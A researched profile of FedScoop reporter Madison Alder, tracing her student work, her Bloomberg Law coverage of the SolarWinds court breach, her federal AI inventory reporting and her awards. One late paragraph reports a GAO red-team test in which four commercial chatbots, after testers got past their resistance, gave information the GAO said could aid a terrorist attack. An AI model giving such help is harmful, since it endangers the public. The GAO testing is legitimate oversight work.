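# Madison Alder: the career of a FedScoop technology reporter

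## What the published biographies say

Madison Alder reports on technology in the US federal government, including agencies' use of artificial intelligence, for FedScoop, a trade news site in Washington. She graduated from Arizona State University, where she studied at the Walter Cronkite School of Journalism and Mass Communication. She began reporting for Bloomberg Law, a subscription legal news and research service, in July 2017. She had moved to FedScoop by about June 2023 and was still reporting there in October 2026.

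Most of that outline comes from FedScoop's staff biography of Alder and two notices in Talking Biz News, a site that reports job moves in business journalism. Each is a few sentences long. One notice ran when Alder changed beats (the subject or institution a reporter covers) at Bloomberg Law, and the other when she left. The three texts agree on the order of her jobs, and most of their differences have ordinary explanations.

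### The school and the two employers

The Cronkite School trains journalism students partly by having them staff its news service, Cronkite News, which has a bureau in Washington. Alysa Horton, a more recent student, was a Washington correspondent for the service while finishing a master's degree and had interned at The Arizona Republic, a Phoenix daily, according to her Small Wars Journal profile. Talking Biz News reported in its notice of Alder's change of beat that she had interned at the same paper during college, and also at Bloomberg.

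Bloomberg Law sells a package of legal news, research tools and practical guidance. Its customers are law firms, corporations and government agencies, according to *Bloomberg Law*, a profile in The National Law Review written in marketing language. A reporter there writes mainly for people who need the news for their work, such as lawyers following a court nomination or benefits specialists following a new rule.

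FedScoop also has a professional readership, though a different one. It belongs to Scoop News Group, whose other sites cover defense, cybersecurity, state government, education and AI. FedScoop says on its staff page that its website, newsletter and events bring together officials from the White House and federal agencies, academics and technology companies. It also reports more than 7.1 million "monthly unique engagements", a figure meant for advertisers that is hard to convert into a number of readers. Roush (2025), in *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter*, reproduced a job advertisement in which FedScoop describes the subject its reporters cover as a federal technology market worth more than $100 billion a year, in which agencies are trying to fend off cyberattacks and adopt cloud computing and AI.

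### The beat at FedScoop

FedScoop's staff biography, *Madison Alder*, gives her beat as government technology, including tracking government uses of artificial intelligence and monitoring changes in federal contracting. This describes published work, which anyone can check against her bylines. The biography also says she is "broadly interested in issues involving health, law, and data," but does not tie that interest to particular stories or a formal assignment.

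Her job title is "technology reporter" in the notice of her hiring and "reporter" in FedScoop's biography and staff page. The longer title seems to describe her work, and nothing indicates a change in rank.

Alder covers a wider range of subjects than her biography suggests. Below the biography, FedScoop lists her articles, including four from around November 2025. One is an exclusive on the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) giving its whole staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Two others cover Senator Elizabeth Warren's demand that the White House promise not to bail out OpenAI and a possible executive order to override state AI laws. The fourth, which FedScoop files as a workforce story, is about federal workers whose job status was still unsettled a week after a government shutdown ended.

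Alder also covered the federal workforce early on. An older page of FedScoop's *Madison Alder* archive lists a story on federal employees getting extra leave in 2023, next to one on the federal courts' interest in simulated cyberattacks. The biography does not mention the workforce, a recurring subject of Alder's reporting, though its wording ("has included") allows for subjects beyond the two it names.

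One recent article covers several of these areas, including law, data, the federal workforce and technology. In *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, Alder (2026) reported a court decision against the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. Judge Denise Cote found that the government had not credibly explained why DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting and technology team, needed employees' personal information for a technology project to modernize the agency.

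### Education and the Bloomberg years

FedScoop lists only the Cronkite School for Alder's education. Chris Roush gave more detail in *FedScoop hires Bloomberg Industry’s Alder to cover tech*, his Talking Biz News notice of the move. He listed a journalism degree with a political science minor and a certificate in socio-legal studies, the study of how law works in society.

The minor and the certificate therefore rest on one source. Hiring notices usually draw on information from the new employer or the new hire, so Roush's agreement with FedScoop about the school is weaker confirmation than two separate inquiries would be. There is still little reason to doubt the degree, since a false one would be easy to expose and the earlier Talking Biz News notice also lists her as a graduate of Arizona State. Neither Roush nor FedScoop describes the certificate as preparation for covering the courts.

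FedScoop lists Alder's previous employer as Bloomberg Law, while Roush lists it as Bloomberg Industry Group. Both refer to the same job, since Bloomberg Law is a product of Bloomberg Industry Group.

The company began in 1929 as the Bureau of National Affairs, a publisher of legal and regulatory news. Bloomberg L.P., the financial information company, bought it in 2011. In January 2014 the company, by then renamed Bloomberg BNA, took over the daily operation of Bloomberg Law. It became Bloomberg Industry Group in September 2019. When Alder started in July 2017, it was still called Bloomberg BNA, a name that appears in none of the accounts of her career.

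The company itself switches between the two names. When the former Washington Post reporter Keith L. Alexander joined as editor-at-large, Bloomberg Industry Group (2025) said he would work in the Bloomberg Industry Group newsroom but also referred to his reporting "at Bloomberg Law". The release identified Cesca Antonelli as editor-in-chief of Bloomberg Industry Group, while The National Law Review lists her as editor-in-chief at Bloomberg Law. Talking Biz News wrote only that Alder had interned at "Bloomberg", which could mean the parent company's news service or the legal publisher.

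All three accounts agree on what she covered there, if their labels are read loosely. FedScoop lists the federal judiciary, health policy and employee benefits, and Roush lists the judiciary, employee benefits and health care. Only the earlier notice gives a sense of the order, describing Alder as a health care reporter moving to the judiciary who had also covered benefits and compensation. She likely covered benefits first, then health care, then the courts, the reverse of the order in FedScoop's list.

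Talking Biz News also reported that a colleague, Shira Stein, was taking over the HHS beat at Bloomberg Law. This seems to have been the beat Alder was giving up, though the notice does not state it explicitly. If so, the Claude exclusive years later was about a department she had once covered for a different audience.

Roush credited her with breaking news about judicial nominations and being the first journalist to reveal details of a cyberattack on the federal court system in early 2021. Claims like these need more checking than a job title does. An employer knows whom it has hired, but confirming that a reporter was first with a story requires comparing it with earlier articles.

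Reporters.io, a directory that sorts journalists by subject, correctly lists Alder as a reporter at FedScoop in its entry *Madison Alder*. However, the description still reflects her earlier benefits beat and reads "Employment law, pensions, benefits, and compensation multimedia stories". The coverage areas repeat those four subjects and add "tech", but omit health care and the judiciary.

Someone, or some program, seems to have updated the employer and left the old description in place. The entry therefore pairs her current job with a beat from at least two assignments earlier. A publicist relying on it would send pension stories to a reporter who covers government technology. The directory's list of 30 "similar" journalists includes people who write about employment tax and human resources compliance, perhaps because it is based on the same old labels. The entry is decent evidence that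 she once covered benefits but poor evidence of what she covers now. Because it has no date, readers could easily mistake it for a current profile.

### Dates and gaps

The biographies are reliable on Alder's posts and subjects but give few dates. FedScoop's gives no years, and the site prints the same paragraph above articles from 2023 and late 2025, so it cannot show when her beat became what it is now. The only explicit starting date in any of the biographies is July 2017, at Bloomberg Law. The other dates have to come from her articles and from what is known about her colleagues.

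Stein's career helps date Alder's move to the judiciary beat. Roush (2018) reported in *Bloomberg Law hires Stein to cover Medicare* on May 29 of that year that Stein had just started at Bloomberg Law, covering Medicare. The notice that Stein was taking over HHS must be later than that. By early 2021, Alder was on the judiciary beat and reporting on the court cyberattack. She therefore changed beats between those dates, a window of more than two and a half years.

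The date of Alder's move to FedScoop can be narrowed in a similar way. She moved after the cyberattack story, since Roush's hiring notice refers back to it. An early story in her FedScoop archive covers President Biden meeting technology leaders and academics on AI regulation. *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), the official transcript, records such a meeting in San Francisco on June 20, 2023. The story's headline treats the meeting as current news, so the story very probably appeared within a day or so of it, though Alder may have started at FedScoop some time before.

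The date of the hiring notice would settle most of this, but it is unknown. Talking Biz News lists the notice directly above one saying that FedScoop had hired another technology reporter, Rebecca Heilweil. If the site lists its newest items first, as news sites generally do, Alder was hired after Heilweil, though this doesn't establish the year. An advertisement further down the list sought a FedScoop technology reporter who could handle daily news but was mainly interested in "enterprise journalism", meaning stories that reporters find themselves rather than take from the day's announcements. It is unclear whether Alder, Heilweil or someone else filled that vacancy.

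The biographies also omit her graduation year. She probably graduated by 2017, when she started at Bloomberg Law, but the start date does not prove it. An April 2016 Cronkite News story may be an example of her student reporting. The Arizona Capitol Times author page, *Madison Adler, Cronkite News*, credits it to "Adler" rather than "Alder". This is probably a misspelling, because the names are nearly identical and Cronkite News is her school's news service.

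The accounts also give no reason for her move from covering courts to covering government technology. Neither Talking Biz News notice quotes her, and FedScoop's biography lists one job after the other. She may have preferred the new beat, an opening may have come up, or both, and nothing in these texts favors one explanation.

In the timeline below, "documented" means that a source states the date, and "bounded" means that bylines or other dated events establish the earliest possible date, the latest possible date, or both.

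| Event | Date | Status and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Student reporting for Cronkite News | April 2016 | Bounded by one byline, spelled "Adler" and probably hers: Arizona Capitol Times |
| Internships at The Arizona Republic and Bloomberg | During college | Years unknown |
| Graduation from Arizona State University | Probably by 2017 | Year unknown |
| Start at Bloomberg Law | July 2017 | Documented: Talking Biz News |
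| Move from benefits to health care | Before the judiciary beat | Date unknown |
| Move to the judiciary beat | Between late May 2018 and early 2021 | Bounded by Stein's arrival and the court cyberattack story |
| Start at FedScoop | Between early 2021 and about June 20, 2023 | Bounded by the cyberattack story and the story on Biden's AI meeting |
| Notice of the FedScoop hiring | After early 2021 | Exact date unknown |
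| Still reporting for FedScoop | October 21, 2026 | Documented by a dated byline: Alder |

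## Reporting before FedScoop: Arizona State and Bloomberg Law

Alder's student articles cover part of the period before she joined Bloomberg Law in July 2017. Some are campus stories from Phoenix, and others come from Washington, where she worked in the Cronkite News bureau in spring 2016. She must have written far more at Bloomberg Law, but the most important article for checking her record is a January 2021 story about a breach of the federal courts' filing system. Talking Biz News singled out that story when FedScoop hired her.

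### Campus reporting in Phoenix

Downtown Devil, a student news site for Arizona State's downtown Phoenix campus, lists three articles by Alder. In one, she reported that the university was the first in the country to join Employers of National Service, a program that President Obama launched to help former AmeriCorps and Peace Corps members find jobs. In another, she wrote about the expansion of the Phoenix Biomedical Campus, which threatened to displace several long-standing buildings in the historic Evans Churchill community. She also covered a talk at the Cronkite School by Rob King, an ESPN vice president, who advised students to be patient when looking for jobs and creative in the newsroom.

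The site gives no dates for the three stories. They are ordinary campus assignments, and only the one on national service involves the federal government, from a local angle.

Her work for the Cronkite School's magazine, *The Cronkite Journal*, is easier to date. The school probably finished the 2014-2015 issue in late 2014, because the issue describes an October 2014 triathlon in the past tense and bureaus due to open in January 2015 in the future tense. It lists Alder as one of nine staff writers, and at least three of its stories carry her name.

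Two of the three stories are profiles of people the school had just hired. Tom Feuer, a former Fox Sports executive producer who had covered 10 Olympic Games, was starting a sports bureau in Los Angeles. Rebecca Blatt, a former senior editor at the Washington public radio station WAMU, was running a bureau built around the Public Insight Network, a database of people who have volunteered to share what they know with journalists. Blatt's students used it to find sources for newsrooms around the country. The third and longest story is about how reporters in the Cronkite News bureaus in Phoenix and Washington were learning to work in text, photographs and video at once.

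These stories show that Alder was interviewing people and writing for print by 2014. They are weaker evidence of independent reporting, because the magazine's purpose was to promote the school. Two of the people she quoted, associate dean Kristin Gilger and Phoenix bureau director Steve Elliott, were also contributing editors of the issue.

The 2015-2016 *Cronkite Journal* lists 11 staff writers, including three of Alder's colleagues from the year before, but not Alder. Her regular work for the magazine seems to have ended after one issue, though she could have made a single contribution without being listed, since neither issue's masthead has a category for occasional writers.

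### The State of the Union assignment

Alder's story on the two bureaus described the Washington bureau, where she would work just over a year later. It had opened in 2011, and its students covered Congress, the White House, the Supreme Court and federal agencies for readers in Arizona. Its director, Steve Crane, had been a political reporter and editor at The Washington Times. One student, Colton Gavin, told her about learning to use a smartphone for photographs and quick video interviews on Capitol Hill. The Associated Press distributed some of his pictures, though he had never thought of himself as a photojournalist.

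Alder covered the State of the Union address on the second day of her own semester at the bureau. She described the experience in *D.C. adventures*, a first-person column in Arizona State's student newspaper, The State Press. The column doesn't give the year, but the names of two bureaumates she mentions, Danika and Sammy, point to 2016. Danika Worthington co-wrote the Cronkite News story on that year's speech, *Arizona Lawmakers Split on Obama’s Final State of the Union Address* (Weber and Worthington, 2016), and Samantha Witherwax took a photograph that ran with it. The speech was on Tuesday, January 12, 2016, so the semester began on about January 11, and Alder expected it to last four months.

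At 3 p.m. that Tuesday, the bureau director, whom Alder calls Steve and who was almost certainly Crane, brought two cameras into the newsroom. One was for Alder and the other for Worthington, who was also due to interview a guest attending the address. Alder was due to interview a congresswoman at 4 p.m. in the Capitol's Statuary Hall, near the House chamber. The camera was a DSLR, a type she had used successfully only once before. She left at 3:08 after a quick briefing.

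The trip from the bureau normally took about 45 minutes. She ran to the Metro, rode to Union Station, cleared security and took the Senate subway. She reached the corridor outside Statuary Hall at 3:54. The interviews and photographs took 20 minutes. Alder then gave her memory card to Worthington, who was going back to the bureau, so that Crane could publish the pictures with the article.

Crane let her choose whether to return or stay for the speech, and she stayed. The story was finished at 5:32 p.m. If the interview started on time, that left a little over an hour for writing and editing. The column doesn't name the congresswoman or give the article's headline, so the account is hard to match to a published story.

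Security staff were due to sweep the building at 6:30 p.m., after which nobody could enter or leave until the speech ended. A credentials problem delayed the other students at security, and they joined Alder at 6:26. They took places along a roped aisle in Statuary Hall, where reporters try to get comments from politicians walking to and from the House chamber.

The students were looking for Arizona's members of Congress. Senator John McCain walked past on his phone, Representative Ruben Gallego followed, and neither commented. During the speech the students listened to audio from other people's phones and tablets. Afterward they got photographs and comments from several members of the Arizona delegation, posted on Twitter, and texted quotes to Crane and two reporters with him at the bureau. Alder said the whole trip took seven hours.

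The column is a comic piece by a participant, but the published story fits it well. Weber and Worthington quoted McCain only from a prepared statement, as expected if he had said nothing on the way in. They also quoted Gallego, who praised the speech's tone but wanted more on immigration reform. Weber and Worthington were probably the two reporters at the bureau, since Alder had seen Worthington head back there that afternoon.

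Alder's name does not appear in their story. If the story used the quotes she and the others texted, her byline alone would understate what she reported that evening. Bylines can be an incomplete record of any reporter's early career, especially at a bureau where students gathered material for each other.

### The Supreme Court story and the "Adler" byline

The clearest example of her Washington reporting comes from later in the semester. On April 18, 2016, the Supreme Court heard a challenge by 26 states, including Arizona, to two Obama administration policies on deportation. One would have expanded Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let some immigrants brought to the country illegally as children apply for a two-year delay of deportation. The other, known as DAPA, would have offered similar protection to parents of US citizens and permanent residents. A federal district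 judge had blocked both policies nationwide after Texas sued.

Cronkite News' *Thousands rally as Supreme Court hears challenge to DACA/DAPA* (2016) reported from the crowd outside. Claudia Faudoa of Phoenix, who had come with the advocacy group Promise Arizona, said she was undocumented. Laura Reyes, who was due to start college that fall, wanted the policies to take effect partly so she could pay in-state tuition. Carrie Severino of the Judicial Crisis Network argued against the policies, saying that immigration reform had to go through Congress and that the president could not make the change alone.

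The story also cited a Migration Policy Institute estimate that 137,000 people in Arizona were eligible for one of the programs, out of about 5 million nationwide. The court was one justice short, and a 4-4 split would leave the lower courts' rulings in place.

The Arizona Capitol Times republished the story the next day under the same headline, *Thousands rally as Supreme Court hears challenge to DACA/DAPA* (Adler, 2016). The original strengthens the case that "Adler" is a misspelling. It ran with seven photographs credited to "Madison Alder/Cronkite News", so a Madison Alder was outside the court that day. The byline could be right only if Cronkite News had both a Madison Alder and a Madison Adler working on the same story.

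The Arizona Capitol Times author page for "Adler" lists only this article, and its email address is an obvious placeholder. Someone at the paper may have created the profile quickly to publish an outside story. That would have been routine, because Cronkite News supplied stories to many newsrooms. The Cronkite School reported that Cronkite News distributed 700 stories in 2013-2014 and that 34 Arizona outlets published its work.

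The photo credits prove only that Alder took the pictures. The Capitol Times byline, once corrected, is the evidence that she also wrote the article. Cronkite News credited Lauren Clark with the video and with contributing to the report, which implies that someone else was the main author. Alder is by far the most likely candidate.

### Bloomberg Law and the court breach

According to her biographies, Alder covered the federal judiciary at Bloomberg Law, and a signed article supports this. In *SolarWinds Hack Compromises U.S. Courts Electronic Filings* (Alder, 2021), she reported on January 6, 2021 that hackers had apparently breached the courts' electronic filing system. Bloomberg Law listed her as a reporter in Washington.

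That establishes a date by which she was reporting on the judiciary, but not when she took over the beat or in what order she held her earlier beats.

The breach began with SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software helps organizations manage their computer networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a news site on computer crime, hackers began hiding malicious code in Orion updates as early as March 2020. About 18,000 customers received the updates, which gave the hackers a way into their networks. US intelligence agencies suspected Russia.

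In the courts' case, the worry was Case Management/Electronic Case Files, the system that stores documents filed in federal cases. Most of its files are public, and anyone can buy copies through the PACER database. It also held sealed filings, which only the court and certain parties may see and which can include trade secrets, the identities of confidential informants, or requests to find out whom a suspect has been phoning. Nicholas Weaver, a computer science lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity that the system did not contain documents classified for national security reasons. He still thought it would be a "treasure trove" for the Russians, because investigators often file requests about a suspect's calls before the suspect knows about the case.

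The Administrative Office of the US Courts described an "apparent compromise" of the system's confidentiality, which was still under investigation. It said that vulnerabilities in the system put sealed filings in particular at great risk, but it did not say that anyone had taken documents. The headline on Alder's article is more definite, though her first sentence keeps the word "apparent".

Alder reported that the courts had suspended all use of Orion after a Department of Homeland Security directive in December. The department was helping the courts audit the filing system, according to a memo to them from James Duff, the Administrative Office's director.

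The courts also changed how they handled their most sensitive documents. Lawyers would have to submit these on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and court staff would store them on a computer not connected to the main filing system. Each court would decide which documents were sensitive enough. The Administrative Office said the change would not reduce public access, since sealed records were already confidential.

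### Was Alder first?

Roush's hiring notice credited Alder with being first to reveal details of this attack. Her article is time-stamped 7:51 p.m. UTC, or 2:51 p.m. in Washington. The headline ends in "(1)", which Bloomberg normally uses to mark an updated story, so an earlier version may have appeared.

Alder certainly published before KrebsOnSecurity, whose January 7 report had much more detail. It quoted an anonymous source who said the attackers had "hit hard" and installed a second piece of malware on the Administrative Office's network. The source's account suggested that the hackers had deliberately chosen the courts for deeper access, beyond the initial infection that reached all 18,000 customers. Alder's shorter article included none of this, so the hiring notice's claim is accurate only if "details" means the basic facts of the breach and the courts' response.

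She published a day before one outlet but was not necessarily first. Other reporters could have published the same afternoon, although many Washington newsrooms were by then busy with the attack on the Capitol.

It is also unclear whether she broke the news of the breach or reported an announcement. Her article attributes the news to the Administrative Office, which published its statement the same day. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the courts' acknowledgment came "hours after" the Justice Department said the SolarWinds hackers had breached it too. If the Justice Department's disclosure came in the early afternoon, Alder probably got the information and published her article before the courts released their statement. If it came in the morning, she may have been working from a public announcement.

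The claim is plausible but so far unproven. The exact times of the two government statements would do much to settle it. The article shows that she reported the breach on the day it became public, with details of how the courts were responding.

The hiring notice's other claim, that she broke news about judicial nominations, is harder to assess. Checking it would require a dated story about a particular nominee to compare with the White House announcement and competing coverage. The court breach article doesn't help because it is about the judiciary's computer systems.

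## Joining FedScoop and covering federal AI

The earliest FedScoop bylines found for Alder date from late June 2023. One of those stories was about AI, but FedScoop had hired her as a general technology reporter. By early August, she and a colleague had published a comparison of how more than 20 large agencies tracked their own AI. She has regularly covered federal AI since then, along with websites, personnel policy and scientific data.

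### The first bylines

Alder's three earliest known stories appeared within about ten days. One covered President Biden's AI meeting of June 20, 2023. Another, *Most federal workers to get more leave in 2023, OPM says*, reported on an Office of Personnel Management (OPM) memo that gave most federal employees four to eight extra hours off. She wrote that OPM had sent the memo on Monday, and My Federal Retirement's *Additional Pay Period in 2023 Could Affect ‘Use or Lose’ Annual Leave* (2023) dates it to June 26, so her story ran that week.

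Between those two, FedScoop lists *Federal courts exploring breach and attack simulation for cyber threats*, a story about the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the body at the center of the breach Alder had covered at Bloomberg Law. The office was looking for a product that would continuously test the courts' security by simulating attacks. The story cited judiciary figures showing that the courts' defenses had stopped about 600 million "harmful events" in 2022, up from 43 million in 2020.

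Alder probably joined FedScoop in June 2023 or shortly before. No earlier FedScoop byline of hers has turned up, and reporters at a daily news site usually publish several stories a week. An earlier byline may exist, so she could have started before June.

AI, court cybersecurity and annual leave are a typical mix for a general technology post. Roush did not mention AI in his notice of Alder's hiring. Rebecca Heilweil, who had the same title, also had a broad assignment. According to Talking Biz News' *FedScoop hires Heilweil as tech reporter*, she was to cover IT and technology policy at agencies including NASA and the Department of Transportation. AI seems to have become a specialty for Alder within weeks, as part of a wider job.

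### The AI inventory investigation

In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, to list their current and planned uses of AI and check them against a set of principles. Agencies had to share these AI use case inventories with each other and, each year, publish whatever was not classified or sensitive.

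Alder and Heilweil's FedScoop article *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* examined how well the government was tracking its AI. It came out on or before August 4, 2023, when FedScoop updated it to mention a NASA inventory.

The reporters reviewed the inventories of the more than 20 large agencies that must have a chief financial officer by law. They looked at how each agency had searched for AI, how much it disclosed about each use and when it published. They also compared the inventories with public sources such as announcements and official reports, and asked agencies to explain the differences. This comparison could catch an omission only if someone had disclosed the tool elsewhere, so it could show that inventories were incomplete but not how much was missing.

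The Small Business Administration (SBA) was the clearest case. In an inventory dated May 2023, it said it had checked the systems it tracks under a federal information security law and found no AI. That same month, an announcement on the SBA's website and an article in Inc. magazine discussed its use of AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that "phase one" of the search had focused on AI that supported the agency's internal efficiency. That may explain the omission, but the executive order did not limit the inventories to internal tools.

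The Transportation Security Administration listed one use of AI, a program for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports, and left out its facial recognition program. Its parent department did not respond to FedScoop.

The evidence against the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was weaker. HUD reported no AI, although a February 2020 report to another federal body had identified a prototype chatbot there, and in December 2020 HUD had described plans for an AI chatbot at the Federal Housing Administration. HUD could have dropped both by 2023. It did not answer FedScoop's questions.

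The Department of Transportation's public list of AI uses disclosed that the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic office used ChatGPT to help write code. When FedScoop's reporters asked about the entry, the department deleted it and said it had listed the use in "error". Agencies seemed to have no standard procedure for removing a use from their lists.

Some of the inconsistency came from the rules. Agencies had to list planned uses but not research and development, and the line between the two was unclear. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, left several tools out of a July 2022 presentation because they were still in development. The council of federal chief information officers had told agencies to share their first inventories by March 22, 2022, but its public guidance for 2023 included no deadline.

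Agencies also differed in how they searched for AI uses and how much detail they reported. The EPA and the Education Department asked their offices to report what they used, while the Labor Department found most of its examples through its own AI center. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) included details such as when a use began and whether a contractor was involved, while the State Department gave only a name, a summary and the responsible office. Given these differences, a longer inventory could simply mean that an agency had searched more thoroughly.

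Researchers at Stanford Law School and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had already warned about poor compliance, and Alder and Heilweil credited them. Their reporting added specific, recent examples and, where agencies answered, the reasons behind them.

They had less success finding out whether agencies had checked their AI against the order's principles. The Labor Department, the Agriculture Department and USAID said none of their uses conflicted with the order. The State Department said it was adjusting or retiring uses where necessary but did not name any. Many agencies did not reply.

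Those findings concerned the 2023 inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, five times the 2023 total, but that over 85% of deployed "high-impact" uses lacked some required information about managing risk.

### AI stories in 2025 and 2026

Alder published her exclusive on Claude at the Department of Health and Human Services on or after November 18, 2025, more than two years after the inventory investigation. FedScoop lists it above an older story that has a photograph taken on that date.

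Alder (2026) mentioned the inventories again in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, an August 28 story about AI in federal hiring. Alder reported that OPM had told agencies that several common uses generally did not count as high-impact, including writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and reviewing files before an offer. High-impact uses bring extra duties, such as testing a tool before deployment, assessing its impact and monitoring it for harm.

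Under White House policy, officials presume that AI used in employment decisions is high-impact if it serves as "a principal basis" for the decision. OPM argued that AI usually isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI-assisted work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. His main worry was that tools that assess, summarize and recommend candidates could strongly influence who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards. He added that a number of agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest inventories.

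The disagreement is partly about a change in the rules. According to Brookings, the Biden administration's test covered AI that controlled or "significantly" influenced an outcome. A tool that recommends candidates could easily meet that test but not the narrower "principal basis" test.

Brookings found some support for Anex-Ries's point about the inventories. Agencies downgraded 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, and in more than half of those cases they argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Still, 85% of the higher-risk uses that Brookings could match across the two years kept their status.

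In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. On November 19, Alder (2026) reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that all four had given information that the GAO said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. The testers met some resistance from the chatbots but got around it. All four developers said their products had improved since the tests.

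Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. The GAO ran only one test on each chatbot and used two different scenarios, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

Alder noted that the GAO usually reviews government functions, so the study was unusual for the agency. It also differed from the usual subjects of her AI reporting because it tested commercial products rather than agencies' use of them. The article, published about a month after her October 2026 court story on employee records, is the latest found under her byline. No notice of a new job or title has been found.

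### Stories outside AI

Much of Alder's work is about how government runs its technology in general, as two articles from September 2026 show. In *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA*, Alder (2026) reported on an open letter that dozens of software developers and former government employees shared exclusively with FedScoop. The design system is a set of tested building blocks that federal, state and local governments use for their websites, so one defect can spread to thousands of sites.

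The letter's signers objected to several recent moves by the General Services Administration (GSA). The agency had put the system's lead official on leave, removed outside contributors from the public code repository and added AI programs. A newcomer to the project had also announced plans to automate as much accessibility testing as possible. Experts said automation could not yet replace human review.

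AI is part of this story, but the main dispute is over who maintains software that thousands of websites depend on. FedScoop asked the GSA for comment when it published the article, so the article does not include the agency's response.

The next day, September 30, K. Sophie Will and Alder (2026) reported in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* that the White House had chosen the EPA's chief information officer as the government's top IT official. They relied on several unnamed sources. The White House budget office did not immediately respond, but the previous federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, welcomed the choice on the record.

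### Awards

Alder has won Azbee Awards three years in a row. The American Society of Business Publication Editors (ASBPE) gives these prizes to trade and professional publications, first by region and then nationally. The 2025 competition had more than 800 entries and 68 categories, according to ASBPE's *Announcing the 2025 Regional Azbee Awards of Excellence Winners* (2025). Eighty-three editors, freelancers, designers and journalism professors judged the entries.

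Alder appears in four ASBPE lists of award winners: *2024 Azbee Awards of Excellence Mid Atlantic Region Award Winners* (2024), *2025 Azbee Awards of Excellence Mid Atlantic Region Award Winners* (2025), *2025 Azbee Awards of Excellence National Award Winners* (2025) and *2026 Azbee Awards of Excellence Mid-Atlantic Region Award Winners* (2026).

| Year | Award | Subject of the entry | Credited with Alder |
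|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Regional silver | Government's adoption of AI | Rebecca Heilweil, Caroline Nihill |
| 2025 | Regional silver | Technologies for improving hurricane data | None |
| 2025 | Regional gold and national bronze | A 2024 government technology conference | Matt Bracken, Billy Mitchell |
| 2026 | Regional gold | Breaking news on Trump's AI Action Plan | Miranda Nazzaro, Heilweil, Bracken |
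| 2026 | Regional gold | Interview with OPM director Scott Kupor | None |
| 2026 | Regional silver | Federal workforce and grant cuts | Nazzaro, Bracken, Mitchell |
| 2026 | Regional bronze | Data from the Rubin Observatory | None |
| 2026 | Regional bronze | Federal data under Trump | None |

The eight entries won nine awards because the conference coverage won twice. Only two of the entries were mainly about AI, and both were team efforts. Alder won four awards alone, for stories on hurricanes, an observatory, federal data and the head of OPM.

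The 2024 award very likely covers the inventory investigation. It recognized FedScoop's work on government AI from the previous year, and both of the investigation's authors are among the winners. However, ASBPE lists only the entry's title, not the articles in it.

### How Alder came to cover AI

The order of Alder's jobs and stories is documented, but the reasons for each step are a matter of inference.

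Her earlier beats were good preparation for covering federal AI. The 2021 court breach was a government technology story, and experience with health policy and employment rules would help a reporter covering AI at a health department or in federal hiring. But this does not show that she joined FedScoop to write about AI, or that FedScoop hired her to do so.

Timing is probably the bigger reason Alder came to cover AI. Regulating AI was central to the Biden administration's agenda in mid-2023, so any technology reporter at FedScoop was likely to end up writing about it. Heilweil, who worked on the same investigation, had come from the news site Recode, where her subjects included NASA and electric vehicles.

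K. Sophie Will, Alder's co-author on the federal CIO story, also moved from Bloomberg Law to FedScoop. ASBPE lists her as a Bloomberg Law data reporter in an award-winning entry.

Alder's articles do not reveal her opinion of AI. The inventory headline calls the government's poor tracking "a problem", but it is a news headline, and the sharpest criticism in the article comes from people she and Heilweil interviewed. The objections to the hiring memo likewise come from Anex-Ries. No public statement has turned up in which Alder explains why she left the courts beat or began covering AI.
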